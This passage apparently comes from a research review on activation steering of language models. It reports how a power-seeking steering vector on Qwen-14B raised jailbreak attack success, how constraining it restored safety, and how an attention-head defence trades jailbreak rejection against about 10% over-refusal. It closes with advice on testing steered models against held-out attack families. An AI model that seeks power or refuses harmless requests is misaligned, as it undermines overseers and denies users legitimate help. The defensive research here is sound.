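The strength of the correction also depends on how much the search may change the steered behaviour. For power-seeking on Qwen-14B, the tightest limit on that change recovered most of the safety with little loss of steering. The original vector raised the behaviour rating by 1.64 points out of 10 and attack success by 9.9 points. Under the tightest limit, the behaviour rating still rose by 1.52, while attack success fell to 2.7 points below the unsteered level. The loosest limit lowered attack success by only another 1.3 points and reduced the behaviour gain to 0.65.

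Li and Kasneci steered six behaviours, but refusal was not one of them. Over-refusal may be much harder to correct, because the direction that makes a model answer harmless requests more often may also make it answer disguised harmful ones. Researchers need to test Li and Kasneci's method on Goyal and Daumé's task.

A defence may not need many kinds of attack in its training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rescales selected attention heads. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when trained on three families of harmful prompts, with over-refusal of about 10% in both cases. The technique differs from steering, but the result suggests that what a defence learns in training can matter more than how many attacks the training data includes.

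Developers should therefore use some families of attack to choose the vector and its strength, and keep at least one family for the final test. The test suite should set a separate limit on the rise in attack success for each family. Automatic attacks should search against the steered model, as they did in Xiong and colleagues' study, because prompts that failed on the original model may not be the most effective against the steered one. When the same requests appear inside many jailbreaks, the confidence intervals should treat the copies as related. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 prompts, for example, contain only 100 different requests. A new kind of attack can still succeed, so developers should repeat the test as attacks develop and whenever the vector, layer or coefficient changes.
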